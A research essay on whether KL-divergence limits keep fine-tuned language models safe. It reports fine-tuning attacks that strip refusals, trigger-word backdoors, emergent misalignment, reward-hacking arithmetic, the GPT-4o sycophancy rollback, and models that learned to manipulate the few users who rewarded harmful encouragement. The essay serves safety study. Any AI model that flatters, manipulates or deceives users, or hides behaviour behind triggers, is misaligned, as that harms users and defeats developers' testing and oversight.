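FRPO and GRPO models that had moved equally far in KL kept different amounts of safety, so the damage from a given KL depends on the starting model. A developer who wants to use the relationship between KL and damage would have to measure it for their own model and the behaviours that matter.

Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL on the new task's prompts and forgetting on other prompts. No theorem connects the two, so even a perfect fit on past runs would not give a bound on forgetting. For example, a model could match its base exactly on every chemistry question, and so have zero KL on the chemistry task, yet still obey any request that contains a certain password. Ordinary chemistry training is unlikely to produce such a model, but a developer who relies on that expectation has to test it.

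These studies also measure average outcomes, which would not reveal a rise in rare harms. The evidence is good enough to help a developer choose between training methods or flag a run with unusually high KL for extra tests. It does not justify releasing a low-KL model without testing, and Sabbaghi and colleagues cite earlier findings that even harmless-looking fine-tuning can remove a model's safety guardrails.

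### Training without a penalty

Developers now often leave out the KL penalty. Lambert reports that they used to adjust its coefficient, β, to reach a KL target, as Ziegler and colleagues did, but have moved to a small fixed β, such as 0.05 in the open-instruct training code, or to no penalty. The developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty to speed up improvement. Lambert's own team tried a small penalty in TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal. The penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe sets β to zero.

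One reason is that more training now uses automatic checks of whether an answer is correct, which Lambert considers much less prone to over-optimisation than learned reward models. Another is that training agents has a different problem, which is that the model generating the training samples can drift from the model being updated, because long tasks finish late and the two often run on different software. In TMax, instability grew once tasks exceeded ten turns and did not appear below five. Several recent methods therefore exclude tokens for which the two models' probabilities differ too much. This limits each update but not the total distance from the original model.

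### What the penalty contributes

Alignment researchers disagree about how much of language models' good behaviour comes from limits on KL. Game-playing agents of the 2010s often found absurd ways to score points, and some researchers think language models do this less. This may be because modern algorithms limit how much a model's action probabilities change at each update, so the model mostly repeats strategies that have already worked instead of trying new ones that might earn more reward. Scale and pretraining on human text could also explain the difference.

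Sceptics reply that a KL penalty keeps sentences natural but hardly restrains plans. A model can write reasonable-looking paragraphs that lead to blatant cheating. The token-level results fit this objection, since a few choices early in an answer can set its direction. A penalty on total KL does penalise an unusual plan, but the penalty can be smaller than the reward. Suppose a base model tries a certain cheat once in a million answers, and the cheat earns a reward of 1 where everything else earns 0. With a KL coefficient of β = 0.05, always cheating incurs a penalty of about 0.05 × ln(10⁶) = 0.69. At the optimum, the model cheats in 99.8% of its answers.

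In practice, the model would first have to try the cheat during training. Lambert shows the log of a run of about a million episodes without a KL penalty. A one-in-a-million strategy would be expected to appear about once in a run of that length. A cheat's rarity gives less protection when runs are longer or the cheat is more common, with or without a penalty.

Researchers also disagree about whether closeness to the base model is valuable in itself. Some regard the KL penalty as a practical aid that keeps the model exploring and gives developers time to update the reward model. They think the long-term goal should be to describe more accurately what people want and then optimise for it. Others doubt that people will ever give reliable feedback on the hardest questions, and see closeness to human text as a defence against optimising for bad feedback.

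In *Interactions with other approaches*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues also consider KL limits important, because many rewards make sense only up to a point. They hope RLHF will produce a model that still predicts text, but under a condition that the reward selects, such as "the following text is helpful". However, they warn that a reward for helpfulness fits both a helpful AI and one pretending to be helpful. If the base model assigns both the same probability and both write the same text during training, neither the reward nor the measured KL can distinguish them.

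## Fine-tuned models that lost their safety training

The evidence that a low KL preserves earlier behaviour comes mostly from tests of knowledge and skill. Fine-tuning can also undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, sometimes after only ten examples. Several teams that studied this effect did not report KL. The others measured or penalised it on different kinds of prompts, and what their figures mean depends largely on which prompts they used.

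### Ten examples

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned two safety-trained chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. The researchers gave each model 330 harmful requests that were not in the training data, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that received a 5.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
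|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful requests with harmful answers | 1.8%, 88.8% | 0.3%, 50.0% |
| 100 harmful requests with harmful answers | 1.8%, 91.8% | 0.3%, 80.0% |
| 10 "obedient agent" examples, worst result | 0%, 87.3% | 0%, 72.1% |
| Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset | 5.5%, 31.8% | 0.3%, 16.1% |
| Dolly, another ordinary dataset | 4.5%, 23.9% | 0.6%, 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each test used the system prompt that went with the training data. The first attack on GPT-3.5 cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which doesn't give customers the model's weights. The same attack on Llama took only five updates to the weights.

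The "obedient agent" examples contained nothing harmful. They trained the model to call itself an absolutely obedient agent and to begin its answers by agreeing to the request. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor GPT-4 flagged any of them, so screening the training data is not enough to preserve refusals. The results for Alpaca and Dolly show that customers can also weaken refusals without meaning to.

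Qi, Zeng and colleagues report harm rates, not KL, and we can't infer a minimum KL from those rates. They ran the models at temperature 0, where a model always outputs the most likely next token, so a very small change in probability can reverse an answer. If the first token of a refusal falls from 51% to 49% and the first token of a harmful answer rises from 49% to 51%, the model switches from refusing to complying at a KL of 0.0008 nats. Most refusals by a safety-trained model are probably not this close, so the real changes were probably much larger.

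Fine-tuning on ordinary data seems less damaging to safety in newer models. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on five harmless datasets and tested them on 1,840 unsafe requests. On the four tasks with checkable answers, harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes through the data and then fell. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as at the start, while the 1-billion-parameter Llama was less safe and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen was safer.

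Some of the apparent harm in that study came from a measurement error. Models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes replied to a harmful request with a single letter, and the automatic judge marked many of these replies as unsafe. The team tracked accuracy, coherence and safety, but not KL divergence.

### Refusals a few tokens deep

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) gives a likely reason why the ten-example attack needs so little training. The researchers compared the safety-trained versions of Llama-2 and Gemma with the versions that had only been pretrained. They took 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer written by a jailbroken GPT-3.5, and measured the KL divergence between the two versions' next-token probabilities at every position in those answers. The divergence was much higher at the first few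 tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the pretrained model would.

Two further tests support this reading. The safety-trained Llama-2 began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the team made the pretrained Llama-2 begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. When they gave the safety-trained model the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued the harmful answer in 42.1% of cases. Given the first 40 tokens, it did so in 57.0%.

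The team repeated the attack with 100 harmful examples. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. On the fine-tuned model's own answers to harmful requests, its KL divergence from the safety-trained model again grew most at the first few tokens.

This explains how a model can lose its refusals at a small total KL. Take a model that refuses 98% of harmful requests, and assume that its first token settles whether it refuses. To raise compliance from 2% to 90%, fine-tuning has to change only the probabilities of that token:

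0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.02) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.98) ≈ 3.2 nats

The total is the same however long the harmful answer is. Over 300 tokens it averages about 0.011 nats per token.

Deeper safety training would increase the KL divergence needed to undo it. If the same model, once it had begun a harmful answer, also had a 90% chance of breaking off and refusing at each of ten later points, it would complete a harmful answer about twice in a trillion attempts. Raising that rate to 90% would take about 24 nats.

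Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2 on 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, mixed with ordinary requests. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the resulting model continued harmfully in only 2.8% of cases. Its KL divergence from the pretrained model also rose at later tokens, but the team warns that KL does not show whether a change is an improvement, so they had to test the model to learn that it was safer. Fine-tuning on harmful examples still broke its refusals, because ordinary fine-tuning does not limit how far, in KL, an attacker can move the model.

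### A constraint on the first tokens

A company that runs fine-tuning for its customers can choose the training objective. Qi, Panda and colleagues designed one that resists change where refusals are decided. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes up the probability of each token in the training data. The new objective multiplies that push at position t by a weight

w = 2σ( −βₜ · log( π / π₀ ) )

where σ is the logistic function, π is the fine-tuned model's current probability for the token and π₀ is the safety-trained model's. The weight is 1 at the start of training and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was. The team set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. By the time a token is e² (about 7.4) times as likely as before, the weight is down to 0.04 at positions two to five, but is still 0.90 at later positions.

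After training on 100 harmful examples with this objective, Llama-2 answered 4.6% of harmful requests, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. With the "obedient agent" examples, it answered 8.1% with the objective and 79.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. The protection is incomplete, as the original model answered 1.5% of the requests in the first test.

The constraint also reduced learning somewhat. Ordinary fine-tuning on school mathematics raised Llama-2's accuracy from 25.5% to 41.7%, while constrained fine-tuning raised it to 37.4%. On summarisation and database queries, the two methods scored within two points of each other, and Gemma did no worse on mathematics with the constraint. The team expects attackers may find ways around the constraint. Nor can it protect a model whose weights are public, because anyone can fine-tune such a model with the ordinary objective.

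### Emergent misalignment

Training on a narrow task can also make a model behave badly in ways unrelated to the task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original model gave none. Some answers praised Nazi ideology or argued that AI should enslave humans. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50%.

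The researchers first described this effect in a February 2025 preprint and call it emergent misalignment. It differs from the loss of refusals. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, and models trained to comply with such requests did not show the same broad misalignment. Training on secure code had no similar effect. Training on the same insecure code also had no similar effect when the user in the training examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a class, which suggests that the apparent intent behind the code matters as well as the code itself.

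Stopping training early does not look like a remedy. After about 40 training steps, the misalignment of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model became distinguishable from that of a model trained on secure code, while the coding skill was still improving. The article reports log-probabilities of misaligned answers during training, but not KL divergence.

Researchers still disagree about the cause of the effect and how robust it is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the misalignment but found it very sensitive to minor features of the data. A few good examples seemed to reverse it almost at once, but the paper traced most of this apparent reversal to differences in answer length. With lengths equalised, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) introduces a benchmark that scores refusal separately from eight misaligned behaviours,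 and describes why narrow data generalises so broadly as an open question.

### A KL penalty as a defence

*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) tests whether a KL penalty, which penalizes a model for diverging from the original, prevents emergent misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on four datasets of subtly harmful answers, with and without the penalty. They calculated the penalty only on the narrow training data, then tested the model on general questions and on new questions from the training domain.

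| Training data | Misaligned answers to general questions, without and with the penalty | Misaligned answers in the training domain, without and with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0%, 0.4% | 51.6%, 25.7% |
| Legal advice | 25.3%, 2.2% | 22.7%, 8.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8%, 1.6% | 51.7%, 35.8% |
| Security advice | 26.3%, 2.0% | 16.8%, 6.6% |

The penalty removed at least 90% of the broad misalignment on every dataset. This is evidence for KL limits, because behaviour improved on general questions that the penalty did not cover. However, the original model gave misaligned answers to only 0.08% of those questions, and the model trained on legal advice with the penalty still did so about 28 times as often. Each figure also comes from a single training run.

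The effect may have carried over because the same internal change produces both the narrow and the broad behaviour. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared models' internal activations before and after narrow fine-tuning. The shifts on the training prompts and on the unrelated test prompts were moderately to highly similar. If that holds generally, a penalty that limits the shift on one set of prompts will also tend to limit it on the other.

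The right-hand column of the table shows one drawback of the KL penalty: it also kept the model from learning its narrow task. That is useful when the task is giving bad legal advice, but the penalty applies equally to useful changes. Kaczér and colleagues made up algebra exercises in which the usual operators swap meanings. On the three versions with swapped operators, accuracy reached 30% to 38% with ordinary fine-tuning but stayed at 0% or 1% with the penalty. The penalty did less harm on more realistic tasks. Scores with the penalty were slightly higher on questions in Faroese, a language the model had hardly seen (44.6% against 41.6%), and slightly lower in reinforcement learning on school mathematics (87.7% against 90.7%).

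Kaczér and colleagues got better overall results by changing the training data. They mixed in 5% harmless examples, chosen because deliberately misaligned models assigned them much lower probability than the aligned model did. This reduced broad misalignment by 94% on average and preserved performance on both the narrow task and the swapped-operator exercises, although the models gave more incoherent answers than with the KL penalty. They also cite Soligo and colleagues' finding that the KL defence is fragile, because misalignment spreads again after a little further training without the penalty.

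### A safety instruction in front of every prompt

In the VibeThinker experiment described earlier, Latif and colleagues logged the KL only with a safety instruction in front of each request, so those values do not bound the change in ordinary chat. The instruction told the model to decide first whether a request was safe and to refuse harmful ones. With the instruction, the average reward on validation prompts rose from about 0.85 at step 50 to 0.91 at step 150. Without it, the same step-150 model was not measurably safer than before training, so behaviour under the instruction can be a poor predictor of behaviour in ordinary chat.

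Even if the log had covered ordinary chat, the tighter inequality used earlier would still have allowed an unsafe rate as high as about 93%, given a total of about 1.5 nats and a starting rate of 15.4%.

The log is also an imperfect estimate of the KL under the instruction. The training program sampled answers at temperature 0.7 and left out the least likely tokens, but computed the log from the models' unmodified probabilities, so unlikely tokens on which the two models differed greatly might never have entered the average. Latif and colleagues therefore treat the log as a diagnostic.

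Their appendix also explains how a large change in a model's weights can produce almost no KL. If training moves the weights by a small amount u, then

KL ≈ ½ · uᵀ F u

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's output probabilities change after a small move in each direction. It is an average over particular prompts, here the training prompts preceded by the safety instruction. If a move barely changes the answers to those prompts, F gives it almost no weight, and the model can move far in that direction with little penalty.

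For example, suppose a model has only two weights, which don't interact, and F is 1 for the first and 0.0001 for the second. Moving the first weight by 0.01 or the second by 1 changes the model by 0.00005 nats. Now suppose the second weight matters mainly when the safety instruction is absent, so that its entry in the matrix for ordinary chat is 1. Moving it by 1 then changes the model by about 0.5 nats in ordinary chat, which is 10,000 times the change recorded in the log.

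One way to avoid this dependence on prompts is to limit how far the weights move. Latif and colleagues tested this with evolution strategies, a method that tries many small random changes to the weights and moves towards those that score well. In one version, every step also pulled the weights back towards their original values, equally in all directions. With the pull, the unsafe rate in ordinary chat fell from 15.4% to 9.9%. Without the pull, the rate fell only to 13.8%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The two versions differed by 3.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 6.1.

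The comparison used one training run for each version. To derive a limit on harm from a limit on weights, a developer would also need to know how quickly the unsafe rate can change with the weights, which Latif and colleagues did not estimate.

### Averages over prompts that barely changed

An average KL can be small even when a model changes a lot on rare prompts, as in the earlier example of one changed prompt in 1,000. If harmful requests are that rare, the 3.2 nats in the first-token example add only 0.0032 nats to the average. The VibeThinker log has a larger gap, because it covered no ordinary chat.

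How often this happens in practice is less clear, because none of these studies reports the KL on ordinary prompts after an attack removed a model's refusals. In the KL-penalty experiment, limiting change on narrow data also limited it elsewhere, and in *RL's Razor* the KL on a new task predicted forgetting of old ones. A low KL on one set of prompts is therefore some evidence that the model changed little on others, but it is weaker evidence when the prompts differ in a way that training could exploit, such as the presence of a safety instruction.

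Developers can measure KL separately on harmful requests, as Qi, Panda and colleagues did, so that an average over other prompts doesn't hide changes on them. The result still depends on how the requests are worded. In an audit by Latif and colleagues, the same small Qwen model complied with 13.1% of harmful requests in their original form and 91.5% when the team rewrote them in the most effective of 20 styles. A test set of plainly worded requests may therefore miss the prompts with which a model is most likely to comply.

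An attacker can also hide the change behind a trigger. Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 100 harmful requests ending in three "magic words", paired with harmful answers, and 100 harmful requests without the words, paired with refusals. The model then gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of ordinary harmful requests, close to the original model's 1.8%, but to 63.3% of the same requests when the three words were added. Betley and colleagues likewise produced models whose broad misalignment appeared only when the user's message contained a trigger. A developer who does not know the trigger is unlikely to include it in the test prompts, so the KL measured on those prompts would probably not reflect the harmful change.

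## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a release that passed its tests

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. It did this in ordinary conversations, without a hidden trigger, and users noticed almost at once. Yet the update had done well in OpenAI's evaluations, and the people who tried it before release had liked it.

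### What changed in training

OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, describes the training and testing in more detail. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, called the first account "relatively thin" and welcomed the second.

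For each update, OpenAI follows supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once. The signals reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves. Engineers often test many small changes separately before combining them in one model.

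The April update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI doesn't describe the primary signal or give any weights for the reward signals.

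A reward model can reduce sycophancy even if it sometimes favors sycophantic answers. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that the reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 sometimes preferred sycophantic answers to truthful ones. Using it to pick the best of up to 4,096 answers from a model made deliberately sycophantic still reduced sycophancy, though much less than an ideal reward would have.

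A made-up example shows how changes that pass tests separately can fail together. Suppose a model flatters the user in 20% of its answers to some request before reinforcement learning, and the combined reward scores frank answers 0.4 higher than flattering ones. With a KL coefficient of β = 0.1, the optimal model flatters in only 0.5% of answers. Now suppose that each of three changes adds 0.2 to the score of flattering answers. Any one of them raises the rate to about 3%, still far below the original 20%, but all three together raise it to 65%.

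### The evidence before release

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds to OpenAI's accounts, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. In a trial with some ChatGPT users, a version that employees called HH performed best.

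| Evidence | What it covered | Result for the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, on fixed test sets | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly help for malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidates |
| Small-scale user trial (A/B test) | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users preferred HH and were more likely to return daily |
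| Expert spot checks | How the model came across to experienced staff in conversation | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off |

A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users in exaggerated language. Three employees said that the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI describes the warning more vaguely, saying that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style. Both accounts may be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results, but they differ on how much the company knew.

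OpenAI describes the decision as a choice between favourable numbers and the subjective impressions of a few experts. It launched the update because users in the trial had liked it, and later said the decision was "the wrong call".

The review process made that outcome likely. The tests that could block a launch mainly covered malicious use, and OpenAI used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to stop a release. It had no deployment test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec explicitly discouraged the behaviour. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The experts therefore had to argue against release without a measurement to support them, while nobody had to show that their concern was unfounded.

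### Discovery and rollback

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Complaints started right away. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reported that ChatGPT also reassured people who said they had harmed animals or stopped taking their medication. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

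By Sunday the company could see from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. BGR's *The ChatGPT Personality Update That Drove Everyone Crazy Was Finally Fixed* reports that free users got the older version first. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users, so the fault reached far more people in those few days than the trial had.

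OpenAI said the restored version was more balanced. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, which dated from late March and was known to employees as GG, was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because an earlier version would have lacked improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but they do not attribute these to HH, which was available only briefly.

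### A trial that measured approval

The user trial measured whether people liked the new model, and the new reward signal had trained the model to be liked. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, which then improves the trial result. A larger trial would have measured approval more precisely but could not have separated approval of good answers from approval won by flattery.

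A hypothetical example shows how little evidence such a result provides. Suppose that one update in ten is badly sycophantic, and that 90% of sycophantic updates and 80% of sound ones win their user trial. A win then raises the probability of sycophancy from 10% to 11%. Suppose also that experts feel uneasy about 60% of sycophantic updates and 10% of sound ones, whatever the trial shows. If they feel uneasy about an update that won its trial, the probability rises from 11% to 43%. An impression that nobody can quantify can therefore be better evidence than a precise measurement that would be much the same whether or not the update was sycophantic.

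Whether people prefer a sycophantic model seems to depend on the conversation. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Myra Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science*, with 2,405 participants. After one conversation with a sycophantic AI about a personal conflict, people were surer that they were right and less willing to apologise, yet they trusted the AI more and wanted to use it again. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 participants made decisions about matters such as investments and charitable giving. They rated a chatbot told to be extra sycophantic slightly less useful than the ordinary version, by 0.07 points on a five-point scale. A trial that averages approval over all conversations combines these cases.

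OpenAI clearly needed a test for sycophancy. Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, asks in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* what such a test would have shown. An experiment from five months before the release suggests that the answer depends on how widespread the behaviour is. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In therapy-style chats, the model learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft when users wanted that encouragement. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such replies, the model learned to recognise those users from cues in their background and behaved properly with everyone else.

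Standard benchmarks largely failed to detect the change. In the 2% case, the trained model scored no differently from the original on sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. A language-model judge recognised the most overt cases when it checked answers to the training prompts, but only a developer has access to those prompts. HH was much easier to detect, because it flattered people so widely that even a simple test would probably have caught it.

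### Would a KL limit have caught it?

In its two accounts, OpenAI does not give a KL figure or say whether the training included a KL penalty. Outsiders can't calculate the divergence because OpenAI has not published the weights.

In theory, a KL penalty would have reduced the fault without removing its cause. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study prompts in which the user holds a false belief. They prove that if the reward scores the base model's agreeing answers higher on average than its correcting ones, the optimal model agrees more often than the base model whenever the KL penalty is strong enough. Strengthening the penalty further shrinks the increase but never turns it into a decrease.

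The condition is common in practice. For each prompt, the team generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Best-of-n sampling then made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the others, as the theory predicts.

In the earlier example, the model that flattered in 65% of its answers had a KL of 0.47 nats from the model before reinforcement learning. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.4 lowered the rate to 29%, still above the original 20%, and the KL to 0.02 nats. The frank model, which flattered in only 0.5% of answers, had a KL of 0.20 nats. A limit of 0.1 nats would therefore have accepted a model that had become more sycophantic and rejected one that had almost stopped flattering.

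OpenAI might still have looked more closely if the KL divergence had been unusually large. But the company meant the update to change ChatGPT's personality, so it would have expected a noticeable divergence, and it could not have told from that number alone whether the model had become warmer or more flattering.

The choice of reference model matters too. Closeness to GG would have given little assurance, since GG was already sycophantic. Using an earlier model as the reference doesn't necessarily help either. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in several model families. Accepting a user's wrong answer was already common in the pretrained models, and excessive validation of the user rose sharply during supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning. A penalty for moving away from the supervised model would preserve both forms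 of sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that keeps sycophancy from rising above the base model's level. In the example, subtracting 0.2 from the score of flattering answers would return their rate to 20%. To apply the penalty, a developer needs a reliable detector of sycophantic agreement, and so has to measure the behaviour directly.

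### What OpenAI promised to change

In its second account, OpenAI said it would treat behavioural problems, such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality, as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals "even when metrics like ...". It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its deployment process, give more weight to spot checks, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. The first account had promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction more heavily when using feedback.

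These commitments would have given the experts' doubts more force in April. But OpenAI did not specify how strong a doubt must be to stop a launch, and the judgement remains with the company that wants to release the model. OpenAI also acknowledged that its evaluations would miss some problems, which would be discovered only in use.

### Sycophancy after the rollback

OpenAI's own measurements show a large improvement with GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores of 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o, where lower is better. In early trials with users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. But OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the tests relied on similar scoring, they could share the training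 score's errors, much as the April trial shared the errors of the thumbs-up signal.

Outside evidence on GPT-5 was favourable but narrower in scope. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental-health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

Some users disliked the change. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) reports that OpenAI restored GPT-4o after users objected to its removal, and did not retire it from ChatGPT until February 2026. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

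In a broader independent study, Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard requests for advice to 102 models from 17 companies, including several released in 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, and they found no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024. Sycophantic advice was not necessarily harmful, though. In their experiment, talking to an ordinary chatbot brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together.

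*FIGS* (2026) found that eight recent models, including GPT-6-Astra, were often sycophantic under an ordinary system prompt. An instruction to prioritise accuracy reduced sycophancy in all eight, but it also made them colder towards users who needed support. With the instruction, GPT-6-Astra's rate of such cold responses rose from 0.9% to 15.5%.

Progress in one version also does not reliably carry over to the next. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports an average sycophancy score of 1.43 for Google's Gemini 2.0 models. The score rose to 1.83 for Gemini 2.5 and fell to 1.48 for Gemini 3.0, which was statistically indistinguishable from the Gemini 2.0 score.

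## Ten thousand clean tests: what sampling can show about rare failures

A fault as common as the GPT-4o update's flattery is easy to find by testing. If a fault appears in 10% of answers, 29 randomly chosen tests have a 95% chance of showing it at least once. If it appears in one answer in a million, a 95% chance requires about three million tests. A developer whose tests all come back clean therefore needs to know how rare a fault those tests could have found.

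### What zero failures rule out

Suppose a developer draws 10,000 prompts at random from those that users will send, takes one answer to each and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

For 10,000 clean tests, the limit is about 3 in 10,000. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the tests can't show that. At 100 million uses a day, a rate of 3 in 10,000 means 30,000 failures a day. To lower the limit to one expected failure a day, the developer would need about 300 million clean tests.

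A Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely gives almost the same limit, 3 in 10,000. After 10,000 clean tests, it also gives only even odds that the next 10,000 will all be clean.

The limit assumes that the tests are independent draws from real use and that the check never misses a failure. If an automated judge misses half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6 in 10,000. False alarms also matter in very large test runs. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag 30,000 out of 300 million, and people would have to review them all before calling the run clean.

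### Testing the base model instead

Suppose that only the base model was tested, that it passed all 10,000 tests, and that the fine-tuned model has a KL divergence of 0.1 nats from it on the same prompts. The data-processing inequality then limits the fine-tuned model's failure rate to about 2.8%, based on the base model's limit of 3 in 10,000. About 106 clean tests of the fine-tuned model itself would give the same limit.

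| Clean tests of the base model | 95% limit for the base model | Ceiling for the fine-tuned model at 0.1 nats | Clean tests of the fine-tuned model that give the same limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 2.8% | 106 |
| 3 million | one in a million | 1.2% | 250 |
| 3 billion | one in a billion | 0.7% | 440 |

More testing of the base model hardly helps, because the ceiling falls slowly as the base rate shrinks. The KL would have to be below about 0.00012 nats to keep the ceiling within twice the base model's limit in the first row. A limit on the density ratio preserves much more of the evidence. If the developer uses best-of-16 sampling from the tested base model, the failure rate is at most 16 times the base limit, or about 0.5%, the same limit that 625 clean tests of the new system would give.

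A developer who uses the KL argument still has to run the fine-tuned model, because estimating the KL requires samples of its answers. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell averaged their estimate for the film-review models over 512 prompts. A developer who checked one answer to each of 512 prompts and found no failures could put a limit of 0.6% on the failure rate without using the KL. Checking answers for harm can take far more work than computing their probabilities, especially if it requires an expert, but 106 answers are few enough for one person to read.

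A KL figure can't bound the rate of a harm that nobody thought to test for, because the bound depends on how often the base model causes that harm. Ordinary fine-tuning will usually keep the rate below the 2.8% worst case, but the direct way to check is to test the fine-tuned model.

### The argument from aircraft software

Engineers had to do the same calculation decades before language models. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that their work began with requirements that some safety-critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone takes about three billion hours without a failure, which is 340,000 years for one system or 340 years for a thousand copies running continuously.

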